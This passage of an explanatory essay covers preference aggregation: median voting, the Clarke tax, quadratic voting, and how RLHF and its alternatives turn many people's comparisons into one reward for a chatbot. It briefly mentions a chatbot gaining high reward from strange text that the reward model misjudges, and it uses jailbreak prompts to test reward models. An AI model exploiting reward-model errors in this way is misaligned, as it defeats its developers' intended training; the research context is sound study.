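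### The median

If people are choosing a quantity, such as a budget or a speed limit, the town can use the median, which is the middle report when all the reports are in order. Suppose five committee members are deciding how much to spend on soundproofing, and their ideal amounts are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 thousand. The mean and the median are both 4. If the last member reports 16 instead of 6, the mean rises to 6, the amount she wanted, but the median stays at 4.

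She can't move the median in her favour. Raising her report leaves the median at 4, and lowering it below 4 brings the median down, further from her ideal. The member who wants 2 has the same problem in reverse, and the member who wants 4 already gets it.

Francis Galton made a similar point in 1907 about juries awarding damages and committees setting a sum of money. He objected that the average gives voting power to "cranks" in "proportion to their crankiness", a line quoted in the chapter *Statistical Investigations* of Karl Pearson's *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*.

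The median avoids the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem because it requires single-peaked preferences rather than allowing every possible ranking. Preferences are single-peaked when each person has one ideal point and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with such preferences, the median ideal also beats every other amount in a majority vote. In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) looked for all the strategyproof rules under which people report only their ideal point. Any such rule that treats voters alike and never selects an amount when everyone prefers another must also be a median, though it may include fixed ballots that nobody cast. If the committee added four fixed ballots at 0, for example, the median of all nine would be 2, the lowest of the members' ideals. A town that worries about overspending could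 therefore favour low budgets without giving anyone a reason to lie.

The method fails when people disagree about where to put something that nobody wants nearby. If the town has to place a waste depot along a road, each resident's worst location is their own house, and they like the depot more the further away it is. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) gives a prison as another example. Salvador Barberà and colleagues showed in 2012 that if all preferences of this kind are possible, at most two locations can ever win under a strategyproof rule. The town could hold an honest vote between the two ends of the road, but not among all the sites in between.

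Even with single-peaked preferences, the median loses information about how much people care. Suppose the member who wants to spend 2,000 would lose 10 units of utility for every extra thousand, because she is struggling to pay her taxes, while each of the others would lose 1 unit for every thousand above or below their ideal. At the median of 4,000, the members lose 24 units in total. At 2,000, they would lose only 10. The median would not help with the bypass either. The median of +3,000, +1,000 and −6,000 is +1,000, so the town would build the road, as it would after a vote.

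### The Clarke tax

In 1971, Edward Clarke found a way to keep the magnitudes by charging people for the effect of their reports on everyone else. To apply it to the bypass, the town first adds up the reports and makes its decision. Then, for each person, it works out what it would have decided without that person's report. If the decision would have been the same, the person pays nothing. Otherwise, the person pays the net amount the others lose from the change.

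If everyone reports honestly, the town rejects the bypass. Without Carl's report, the town would have built it, and Ana and Ben would together have gained 4,000, so Carl pays 4,000. He is still better off, because he avoids a loss of 6,000.

| Reports | Decision | Ana pays | Ben pays | Carl pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | no bypass | 0 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Ana claims a gain of 5,001 | bypass | 5,000 | 999 | 0 |
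| Carl admits to a loss of only 3,500 | bypass | 2,500 | 500 | 0 |
| Ana and Ben each claim a gain of 10,000 | bypass | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Ana claims 5,001, she gets her bypass, but she pays 5,000 for something worth 3,000 to her. Carl doesn't gain by understating his loss either. If he reports 3,500, he saves 4,000 in tax but loses 6,000 from the road. He wouldn't pay more if he claimed a loss of 60,000, because his tax depends only on what the others report.

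William Vickrey had used the same idea for auctions in 1961. In his auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Your bid affects whether you win but not the price you pay, so your best bid is exactly what the item is worth to you. In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a related method for sellers. Suppose the town wants to know the least Carl would accept for a trial weekend of lorries. He names a price, and the town then draws an offer at random. If the offer is higher than his price, he receives the offer and puts up with the lorries. If his true price is 120 but he says 200, he might miss an offer of 150 and with it a gain of 30. Tideman and Plassmann note that neither method reliably produces honest answers from people whose choices under risk don't follow expected utility.

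### Why honesty pays under the Clarke tax

Theodore Groves described a whole family of rules that includes Clarke's. Let $X_j(x)$ be the amount that person $j$ reports option $x$ is worth to them, and let $x^*$ be the option with the largest reported total, which the town chooses. Each person $i$ then receives

$$T_i = \sum_{j \neq i} X_j(x^*) - A_i,$$

where $A_i$ is any amount that doesn't depend on $i$'s own report. If $T_i$ is negative, person $i$ pays.

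Ana ends up with her true value for $x^*$, plus everyone else's reported values for it, minus an amount she can't affect. She therefore wants the town to choose the option with the largest sum of her true value and the others' reported values, which it will do if she tells the truth.

Clarke sets $A_i$ to the largest total that the others could get from any option. For Carl this is the 4,000 that Ana and Ben would get from the bypass. They get 0 from the option the town chooses, so $T_i$ is −4,000.

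The town may think it unfair to charge Carl for the quiet he already has. It could instead set every $A_i$ to 0, and it would then reject the bypass and nobody would pay. But if Carl's true loss were 3,500, the town would build the bypass and pay him 4,000, the total gain to Ana and Ben. Ana would pay 2,500 and Ben 500. Each of the three would end up 500 better off than without the bypass, but the town would pay out 1,000 more than it collected. Vickrey found a similar deficit in his scheme for markets and saw no way to avoid it.

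Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that these are the only rules that always choose the option with the largest total and make honest reporting best for each person, whatever others report. Holmstrom (1979) extended the result to cases in which only some valuations are possible, as long as one can move smoothly between them. If the town wants both properties, it therefore has to accept the drawbacks these rules share.

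### Money that nobody in the town can keep

The town collects 4,000 from Carl and can't simply give it back. Suppose it shares the money equally among all three. Ana gets 1,333 if everyone is honest. But if she claims 4,900 instead of 3,000, Ana's and Ben's reported gains add up to 5,900, which is still less than Carl's 6,000. The town still rejects the road, but Carl's tax rises to 5,900 and Ana's share rises to 1,967, so she gains 633 by lying.

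Tideman and Tullock therefore say that the town must waste the money or give it to people who didn't take part. In the bypass case, this leaves the three residents worse off than if the town had built the road after a simple vote. They would have lost 2,000 between them with the road, but with the Clarke tax they avoid the road and lose 4,000 to outsiders.

Green and Laffont showed that no choice of the amounts $A_i$ avoids the problem in every case. Suppose a project affects only Ana and Ben, and each reports either +1,000 or −1,000. The town goes ahead only if both report +1,000. For the transfers to cancel out, the two amounts $A_i$ must add up to the reported total when the town goes ahead, and to 0 when it doesn't. Ana's $A_i$ can depend only on Ben's report, and Ben's only on Ana's.

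| Ana's report | Ben's report | What the two amounts must add up to |
|---|---|---|
| +1,000 | +1,000 | 2,000 |
| −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 |
| +1,000 | −1,000 | 0 |
| −1,000 | +1,000 | 0 |

The top two rows use four numbers, one for each possible report by each person, and these add up to 2,000. In the bottom two rows the same four numbers add up to 0, so no choice of amounts works.

The surplus is usually less of a problem when many people take part. One report among thousands rarely changes the decision, so most people pay nothing. Tideman and Tullock think that with more than about 100 voters, the town could share the money equally without giving people much reason to lie. In small groups, the surplus can be large. In one of their examples, three people choose between three options whose reported totals are \$90, \$80 and \$70. The group gains \$10 by choosing the best option instead of the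 second best, but pays \$60 in tax.

### Agreeing to exaggerate

The last row of the bypass table shows a more serious weakness. If Ana and Ben both claim 10,000, the town builds the road. Neither claim changes the decision by itself, because the other alone exceeds Carl's 6,000. So Ana and Ben pay nothing, and Carl isn't compensated for his loss.

Ana and Ben don't need a contract to make this work. Ben gains nothing by backing out and reporting 1,000, because the road is still built and he still pays 0. Ana takes the larger risk, because she would have to pay 5,000 if Ben backed out. Carl can't defend himself by exaggerating too, because to stop the road he would have to claim a loss of at least 20,000 and pay 20,000 in tax to avoid a loss of 6,000. Anyone who can submit two reports under different names can do the same without a partner.

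Tideman and Tullock accept that their process is vulnerable to coalitions, and say the same is true of every existing method of social choice. Keeping reports secret would help in a large town, since people could promise to exaggerate and then not do it, but two neighbours could still collude because they may not need to check each other's reports.

Tideman and Tullock also discuss a proposal to tear down one person's house and make a park. If others report a larger total gain than the owner's loss, the owner loses the house without compensation. They suggest allowing such proposals only if the owner would receive reasonable compensation. A surveyor would have to set the amount, because an owner who could name it would have reason to inflate it. The tax also gives people little reason to find out what a project is really worth to them, since one report is unlikely to affect the outcome.

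### The expected-externality mechanism

We can keep all the money in the town if we charge people for the average effect of their reports on others instead of the actual effect. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, and separately Kenneth Arrow, proposed this in the late 1970s.

Suppose a plan to make their street one-way affects only Ana and Ben. For each of them, the plan is equally likely to be worth +3,000, +1,000 or −2,000, and these chances are common knowledge. The town goes ahead if the values they report add up to more than zero. If nobody pays, Ana has a reason to report 3,000 when her true gain is 1,000, because the town will then go ahead even if Ben loses 2,000.

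There is a one-in-three chance that Ben is in that position, so this exaggeration costs him 667 on average. The town therefore makes Ana pay Ben 667 more if she reports 3,000 than if she reports 1,000. If her true gain is 1,000, the extra one-in-three chance of getting the plan is worth only 333 to her, so she tells the truth. If her true gain is 3,000, the extra chance is worth 1,000, so she is willing to pay. Keeping the money gives Ben no reason to misreport, because the amount depends only on Ana's report. Ben makes payments to Ana under the same rule.

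The method's weakness is that it relies on probabilities. If Ana has talked to Ben and knows that he would lose 2,000, she can exaggerate her gain and be sure of getting a plan worth 1,000 to her for 667. The town would then go ahead although the true total is −1,000. Honesty is in a person's interest only on average, and only if others are honest too. The town also has to know how likely each valuation is, which is close to what it was trying to find out.

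### Quadratic voting

Lalley and Weyl, in *Quadratic Voting*, write that experience and Vickrey's own warnings suggest his exact scheme is usually impractical. Their alternative lets people buy votes for or against a proposal. Buying $v$ votes costs $v^2$ units of money, so two votes cost 4 and three cost 9. The option with more votes wins, and the organisers share the money among the voters.

Suppose many people take part in the bypass vote, and each extra vote raises the chance of getting one's way by 0.2 percentage points. Each vote is then worth 6 to Ana, 2 to Ben and 12 to Carl. Ana's third vote costs 5 and her fourth would cost 7, so she buys three. Ben buys one vote and Carl buys six. The votes are in the same proportion as their gains and losses, and the total is −2. In general, if each vote changes the chance of success by $p$, someone who stands to gain $U$ does best by maximising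 $pUv - v^2$, which gives

$$v = \frac{pU}{2}.$$

This works because the price is quadratic. If every vote cost the same, a person who found one vote worth buying would also want the next, and the person who cared most would buy as many as possible. If everyone got one free vote, the votes would not measure how much each person cared.

The formula requires everyone to have the same $p$. Someone who expects a close result will buy more votes than an equally affected neighbour who expects a landslide. Lalley and Weyl prove that these problems become negligible as the number of voters grows, if people are rational and act alone. Either condition may fail. For example, Carl pays 36 for six votes, but if he buys one himself and gives five friends 1 each to buy one for his side, he gets the same six votes for 6. Organisers would have to prevent such deals and check everyone's identity.

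Most trials have used a fixed budget of points instead of money, as Hylland and Zeckhauser proposed in an earlier version of the idea. In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives each received 100 tokens to rank bills they wanted to fund. David Quarfoot and colleagues compared the method with an ordinary opinion survey and found that people chose the extremes less often when each extra vote used more points. Alessandra Casella and Luis Sanchez tested it on four proposals for the 2016 California ballot and found that it sometimes let a minority with strong views win. These results suggest that people can use the method and that it captures some information about how strongly they feel. They are weaker evidence that people vote honestly, because most participants had little to gain from lying.

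Points also change what the votes measure. If Carl cares only about the bypass, he can spend all his 100 points on it and get ten votes. If Ana cares that much about both the bypass and a clinic, she can get only seven votes on each. She has less influence on the bypass than Carl because she has to split her points. Without money payments, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite problem also returns. If Ana thinks the clinic will win anyway, she does better by moving her points to the bypass.

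### Honest figures and unequal incomes

Under the Clarke tax, the town rejects the bypass because Carl's 6,000 is larger than Ana's and Ben's combined 4,000. All three figures are honest, but with income weights the total was about +13,400, so the town should have built the road. The tax gives people a reason to say what a project is worth to them in money, but it doesn't measure how much that money matters to them. To outbid Carl, Ana would have to pay 5,000, a fifth of her yearly income. Carl pays 4,000, or 2 per cent of his income, to stop the road.

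The theory behind these taxes leaves out the difference. As Holmstrom notes, Groves assumes preferences are linear in money, so that the last 1,000 a person pays hurts no more than the first. Tideman and Tullock's claims for the process take the existing distribution of wealth as given. Quadratic voting with money has the same limitation, since Carl buys twice as many votes as Ana largely because he can spare the money.

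The town can combine the tax with distributional weights. It multiplies each report by the person's weight, chooses the option with the larger weighted total, and divides each person's tax by their own weight to convert it back into money. Each person still does best by reporting honestly. In the bypass case, Ana's weighted gain is 13,970, Ben's is 1,000 and Carl's weighted loss is 1,520. Without Ana, the town would reject the road by 520, so she pays 520 divided by her weight of 4.66, or about 112. Ben and Carl pay nothing, and the town builds the road.

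The council would still have to choose the weights and check people's incomes. The weighted tax also doesn't compensate Carl. If the council promised to pay him whatever loss he reported, he would again have a reason to exaggerate it.

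## Turning many people's comparisons into one reward for an AI model

A company that trains a chatbot on people's opinions also has to combine what many people want. It usually shows them two answers to the same question and asks which is better, rather than asking them for amounts of money. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these choices into a score for each answer, then trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly. People often disagree about which answer is better, so producing a score means settling their disagreements, though the standard method has no explicit rule for this.

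### RLHF step by step

The company starts with a language model that can already write fluent text. For a given question, let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the probability that this starting model gives answer $x$. The company generates pairs of answers, and people called labellers choose the better answer in each pair.

The company then fits a Bradley-Terry model to these choices. This model assumes that each answer has a reward $r(x)$, and that $x$ beats $y$ with probability

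$$\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a difference of 0 into 50 per cent, a difference of 1 into 73 per cent, and a difference of 5 into 99.3 per cent. The company looks for the rewards that make the observed choices most likely, which means maximising

$$\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log \sigma\big(r(\text{winner})-r(\text{loser})\big).$$

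If $x$ beats $y$ in 75 of 100 comparisons and there are no other answers, the fitted difference between their rewards is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. In practice a neural network, the reward model, computes the rewards, so the company can score answers that nobody has compared.

Finally, the company adjusts the chatbot's probabilities $\pi$ to maximise

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) \;-\; \lambda \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

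The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The penalty makes it harder for the chatbot to get high rewards with strange text that the reward model scores wrongly. The best probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\lambda}$. If two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward 1.1 higher, the chatbot will give that answer 75 per cent of the time when $\lambda$ is 1, 90 per cent when it is 0.5, and almost always when it is 0.1.

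Some companies use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that DPO and RLHF are equivalent in the setting it studies, so its results apply to both.

### Where many people become one

The reward $r(x)$ doesn't depend on who is choosing. Suppose person $i$ has utility $u_i(x)$ for answer $x$ and chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(u_i(x)-u_i(y))$. The company puts everyone's choices into one dataset, so it fits the reward to the average probability

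$$\bar p(x,y)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma\big(u_i(x)-u_i(y)\big).$$

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) explain in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a utilitarian would average the differences in utility, but RLHF first uses the logistic function to convert each difference into a probability between 0 and 1, then averages the probabilities. The resulting reward belongs to what Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical user", whose tastes best explain everyone's choices. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Ali Shirali and colleagues traced the error this causes to a variance term that depends on how much people's preferences differ.

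Suppose 80 per cent of users prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit, and the other 20 per cent prefer B by 10 units. The first group chooses A in 73.1 per cent of comparisons, and the second almost never does. Users therefore choose A in about $0.8 \times 73.1 = 58.5$ per cent of all comparisons, and A gets the higher reward. But the average utility of A minus that of B is $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 10 = -1.2$, so B is better on average. If the chatbot starts by giving the two answers equally often and $\lambda$ is 0.1, training makes it give A about 97 per cent of the time.

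The table shows what happens if we change only how much the minority cares.

| Minority's preference for B | A's share of wins | Reward of A minus reward of B | Average utility of A minus that of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 63.9% | 0.57 | +0.6 |
| 4 units | 58.8% | 0.36 | 0 |
| 10 units | 58.5% | 0.34 | −1.2 |
| 100 units | 58.5% | 0.34 | −19.2 |

Once the minority chooses B nearly every time, a stronger preference for B can hardly change their choices, so the harm from choosing A can grow without limit while the data stay almost the same.

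RLHF is still not the same as a majority vote, because people with mild preferences often choose the answer they like less. In 100 comparisons, someone who prefers A by 1 unit chooses A 73 times and B 27 times, a net gain of 46 choices for A. Someone with an extreme preference for B gives B a net gain of 100, about 2.2 times as many. So if 60 per cent of users preferred A by 1 unit and the other 40 per cent had an extreme preference for B, B would get the higher reward. RLHF gives stronger preferences more weight, but effectively caps that weight.

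### The reward ranks answers by Borda count

With more than two answers, the reward of each depends on how it does against all the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability of being chosen over another answer:

$$BC(a)=\frac1N\sum_b p(a,b).$$

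Here $N$ is the number of answers, $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons between $a$ and $b$ that $a$ wins, and $p(a,a)$ is set to 1/2. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward that can take any value for any answer. It also assumes a small penalty on large rewards, because without one an answer that always won would need an infinite reward.

The proof is short. At the best fit, a small change in any one reward can't improve the objective. Setting the derivative for $r(a)$ to zero gives

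$$\sum_b p(a,b)=\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)+c\,r(a),$$

where the positive constant $c$ comes from the penalty. The left side is $N$ times the Borda count of $a$. The right side increases with $r(a)$ in the same way for every answer, so a higher Borda count always goes with a higher reward.

So adding a third answer can change which of the first two gets the higher reward, just as adding route Z changed the town's choice between X and Y. Suppose 60 per cent of people like a formal answer best, then a friendly one, then a joking one. The other 40 per cent like the friendly answer best, then the joking one, then the formal one. Everyone always chooses the answer they prefer.

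| | Wins against formal | Wins against friendly | Wins against joking | Average against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Friendly | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Joking | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If the company compares only the formal and friendly answers, the formal one gets the higher reward. Once the company adds the joking answer, the friendly answer gets a higher reward than the formal one, although 60 per cent of people still prefer the formal one.

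Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count is a sum of rescaled utilities. For each person, it replaces the utility of an answer with the share of answers that the person likes less, then averages these shares over everyone. If Carl likes an answer better than 90 of 100 others, the answer gets about 0.9 from him, whether he finds it slightly or immensely better. So RLHF contains a rule for comparing utilities between people, much like the rescaling rules the town considered, although the people who use RLHF may never have chosen that rule.

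In their main example, a hypothetical company trains a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers, most of whom have high incomes, whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most say they would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This spares the majority a small inconvenience but may leave poorer students unaware of how they could afford college.

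The fitted reward does rank answers by average utility in some cases. This happens, for example, if each person's utility for an answer equals that answer's average utility plus a random deviation, and the deviations are independent across answers and follow the same reasonably ordinary distribution for every answer. The grant example breaks this condition because one identifiable group has an unusually large stake in one answer.

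A better method of fitting noise-free comparisons can't solve this problem in general. If everyone always chooses the answer they prefer, 80 per cent will choose A and 20 per cent will choose B whether the minority prefers B by 1 unit or by 10, even though A is better on average in the first case and B in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this kind of ambiguity to prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

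Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of mixing standards. Anthropic had published a dataset in which labellers judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then used jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one.

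| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Their method estimates a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number. Mixing the two kinds of comparison widened these ranges relative to the differences between answers, so the method could detect the conflict without data on which standard each labeller had used. When they scored each answer by the bottom of its range, one version of the method ranked the harmful answer higher in 13.4 per cent of cases, and its agreement on helpfulness was 66.2 per cent. These results from real comparisons are evidence that a single reward can hide a conflict. But the conflict was between two sets of instructions, not two groups of people, and the experiment tested reward models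 rather than finished chatbots.

### Majorities that form a cycle

Pooled comparisons can also form a cycle that no set of rewards can reproduce. The rankings of the tunnel, the bypass and no road by Ana, Ben and Carl formed one. Suppose that, in the same way, answer 1 beats answer 2 in two thirds of comparisons, answer 2 beats answer 3 in two thirds, and answer 3 beats answer 1 in two thirds. To match these results, a reward model would need each winner's reward to exceed the loser's by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. But

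$$\big(r(1)-r(2)\big)+\big(r(2)-r(3)\big)+\big(r(3)-r(1)\big)=0,$$

and three differences of 0.69 add up to 2.08. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward and so predicts 50 per cent for every pair. The reward model then treats a strong pattern of disagreement as if nobody could tell the answers apart.

Dong and colleagues use this example to study how much detail a reward model should use. A reward model first turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then computes the reward from it. If the embedding is too coarse, answers 1 and 3 may get the same list and therefore the same reward, even though people prefer answer 3. A finer embedding separates them but also exposes the cycle. Dong and colleagues prove that the unavoidable part of the reward model's error has two components. The first measures the distinctions that the embedding loses, and the second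 measures how far the remaining comparisons are from fitting any single reward. As the embedding gets finer, a lower bound on the first component falls and a lower bound on the second rises.

The same pattern appeared in simulated preferences and in real ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi. The total error was often lowest with an embedding of intermediate size. This is surprising, because a reward model with a finer embedding could always leave the extra detail unused and do at least as well. The rise in total error at larger sizes therefore probably comes from restrictions on the rewards or from imperfect fitting, not from the cycles alone. It is more certain that a better embedding can't remove a real cycle.

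### How much average utility a method can lose

If comparisons don't always reveal which answer is best on average, we can still ask how bad the mistake can be. Gölz and colleagues measure this by distortion:

$$\text{distortion}=\text{worst case of}\;\frac{\text{highest average utility possible}}{\text{average utility the method delivers}}.$$

A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the highest possible average utility, while one with a distortion of 2 may achieve only half of it. In the model, each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and user $i$ chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u_i(x)-u_i(y)))$, where $\beta$ is the same for everyone and sets how consistently people choose. If $\beta$ is 5, someone with utility 1 for one answer and 0 for another chooses the better one 99.3 per cent of the time.

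They first prove a limit on every method when each user makes only one comparison. Suppose $\beta$ is 5 and one of many answers is special. About 2.5 per cent of users get utility 1 from the special answer and 0 from each of the others. Everyone else gets 0 from the special answer and 0.01 from each of the others. With the minority's size set exactly right, its strong preference balances the majority's weak one, and every answer wins half its comparisons against every other.

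The special answer has an average utility of about 0.0247, and the others have 0.0098 each. But the data would look the same if any other answer were the special one, so a method can only guess. With many answers it will almost certainly guess wrong and lose a factor of about 2.5. In general, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

This number is the slope of the logistic curve at zero, divided by its average slope between the smallest and the largest possible preference. When $\beta$ is 5, a tiny preference changes people's choices about 2.5 times as much per unit of utility as the largest possible one.

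More comparisons per user could help, because the company might notice that the same few people choose the special answer every time. But RLHF doesn't use that information, so the same limit applies to it however many comparisons each user makes. The limit also applies to any other method that, when there are $m$ answers, never gives more than a $1/m$ chance to an answer that loses a majority vote against every other answer.

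Some noise in people's choices is useful here. If everyone always chose the answer they preferred, the worst-case loss of any voting rule would grow with the number of answers. With noisy choices, the loss from RLHF has a ceiling that depends only on $\beta$, as long as training can move the chatbot any distance from its starting point. That ceiling is the square of the limit above, or about 6.4 when $\beta$ is 5. For large $\beta$, RLHF's worst-case loss is at least about $\beta$, roughly double the limit for the best method.

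RLHF can do much worse when the chatbot has to stay close to its starting point. The following case, again with $\beta$ at 5, is based on a proof by Gölz and colleagues.

| Answer | Utility for 97% of users | Utility for 3% of users | Average utility | Wins against the full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | – |
| Brief answer | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| Joke | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |

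Suppose the company compares the brief answer and the joke with the full answer several hundred times as often as with each other. The joke beats the full answer slightly more often than the brief answer does, because a few users like it very much, so it gets a higher reward. This does harm only if the chatbot can't learn to give the full answer. Suppose it starts by giving the brief answer and the joke half the time each, and the full answer so rarely that the limit on movement prevents any real increase. RLHF then trains it to tell the joke nearly every time, although the brief answer has 6.5 times the average utility. When users compare those two directly, 71 per cent choose the brief answer, but the company has hardly any such comparisons.

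In cases like this, the worst-case loss grows exponentially with $\beta$, and it has no limit if the choice of one answer in a pair can depend on the choice of the other. This matters for Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks AI models by fitting the same formula to users' comparisons of their answers, because it gives new and highly ranked models more comparisons. All of these bounds are for the worst case, so they show that a popular chatbot or leaderboard could be far from the best one on average, but not how far any existing one is.

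### Nash learning from human feedback

Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed replacing the single reward with a table of contests. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the procedure. The company first trains a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the probability that people choose the first. It then looks for a chatbot that is hard to beat. Imagine two players who each choose a set of probabilities over answers, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, both close to the starting model. The first player wants to win comparisons and the second wants to stop that. The company uses the first player's best strategy:

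$$\pi_{\text{Nash}}=\arg\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}\;\sum_{x,y}\pi_1(x)\,\pi_2(y)\,p(x,y).$$

Since both players have the same options, no permitted alternative can win more than half its comparisons against this strategy. In the three-answer cycle, this strategy gives each answer a third of the time. If the chatbot always gave answer 1, an opponent could always give answer 3 and win two thirds of the comparisons. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that a preference model that depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores is equivalent to the reward model in RLHF. The preference model's extra flexibility therefore matters only when no single reward fits the comparisons.

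Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the best possible distortion, about 2.5 when $\beta$ is 5, whether or not the chatbot has to stay close to its starting point. Let $U(\pi)$ be the average utility that chatbot $\pi$ delivers, and let $\pi^*$ be the permitted chatbot with the highest average utility. Because the logistic curve lies between two straight lines, the win rate of $\pi_{\text{Nash}}$ against $\pi^*$ is at most

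$$\tfrac12+\beta\big(L\,U(\pi_{\text{Nash}})-\ell\,U(\pi^*)\big), \qquad L=\tfrac14,\quad \ell=\frac{\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12}{\beta}.$$

But that win rate is at least a half, since no permitted chatbot beats $\pi_{\text{Nash}}$ on average. So $U(\pi^*)$ is at most $L/\ell$ times $U(\pi_{\text{Nash}})$, which is the limit above. RLHF lacks this protection because it compares each answer with whatever is in the dataset, not with the best chatbot the company could have trained.

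To illustrate a realistic value of $\beta$, Gölz and colleagues suppose that 1 per cent of the time, users choose their least preferred answer over their favourite. Then $\beta$ is about 4.6, and Nash learning always delivers at least 43 per cent of the best possible average utility. They call this quite reasonable for a worst-case guarantee.

But Nash learning doesn't solve the case with the 80 and 20 per cent groups. A wins 58.5 per cent of comparisons, so a chatbot that always gives A can't lose on average, and Nash learning chooses it. If we divide all the utilities by 10 to fit them between 0 and 1, $\beta$ becomes 10 and the guarantee allows a loss of up to a factor of 5. The average utilities are 0.08 for A and 0.2 for B, so choosing A loses a factor of 2.5, which is within the guarantee.

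*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that the guarantee also covers only the average over everyone, not each subgroup, and asks whether a company could give the same guarantee to several groups at once. Groups such as women, pensioners and Spanish speakers overlap, so training separately for every combination of memberships could require up to $2^K$ chatbots for $K$ groups, or 1,024 for ten.

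Some experimental evidence favours Nash learning. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* reports that in experiments by Munos and colleagues, one version won 59.8 per cent of comparisons against an RLHF model at summarising text. But Nash learning is designed to win comparisons, so this doesn't show that it gave people more utility on average. Models are also harder to train this way, because the company has to solve a game between two players instead of maximising a single objective.

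### The sign estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, keep the single reward but change how the company fits it. RLHF fits the reward to match the size of each win rate. The sign estimator is meant only to put the right answer first, by choosing the reward that agrees with the most individual choices.

A method that follows majorities ranks answers by average utility if people's disagreements are symmetric. For any pair of answers, let $t$ be the first answer's average utility minus the second's. Symmetry means that a person's own difference in utility is as likely to be a given amount above $t$ as the same amount below it. If $t$ is 0, the two sides cancel out and each answer wins half the time. If $t$ is positive, everyone is more likely to choose the first answer than they would be at 0, so it wins more than half the time. The majority therefore always prefers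 the answer with the higher average utility.

The assumption fails in the case with the 80 and 20 per cent groups. The average difference is −1.2, with the majority 2.2 above it and the minority 8.8 below it, so the sign estimator also chooses A. With only two answers, it always agrees with RLHF. Aouad and colleagues introduce the problem with a similar example, which their own method can't solve, in which 70 per cent of users slightly prefer one option and 30 per cent strongly prefer the other. The sign estimator has an advantage when a reward model has to apply the same features, such as length or politeness, to many different pairs. RLHF may then distort its estimates to match the size of some win rates and put other pairs in the wrong order.

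The researchers tested the method on 200 "digital twins", each a language model that imitated a real person based on that person's answers to a long survey. For each of 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers, GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each twin was to prefer the first answer. The researchers used these probabilities to calculate a utility function for each twin, and treated the average of these functions as the correct answer. They then generated individual choices and checked how well each method recovered that average.

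With plenty of data, the sign estimator disagreed with the true average in under 8 per cent of pairs, compared with about 13 per cent for RLHF. The angle between the estimated and true directions of utility was 41 degrees, down from 63 with RLHF, where 0 is a perfect match. The researchers didn't make the twins' preferences symmetric, so the method can help even when its main assumption fails. It also did better than an algorithm that sorted users into two, three or five types. But no real person compared answers in this test, and the true average depends on treating a twin's choice probabilities as a measure of how strong its preferences are.

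The method has practical drawbacks. In theory, its error falls with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data. Agreement with individual choices is also hard to maximise because it jumps whenever two answers swap ranks. Aouad and colleagues replace the jumps with a smooth curve that they make steeper as training goes on. The usual approach in machine learning, a convex substitute such as the logistic loss, would essentially turn the method back into RLHF.

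### Choice noise as a hidden common unit

All of these results assume that equally consistent choices show equally strong preferences. To see why this matters, give each person their own noise level $\tau_i$:

$$P_i(x \text{ beats } y)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{u_i(x)-u_i(y)}{\tau_i}\right).$$

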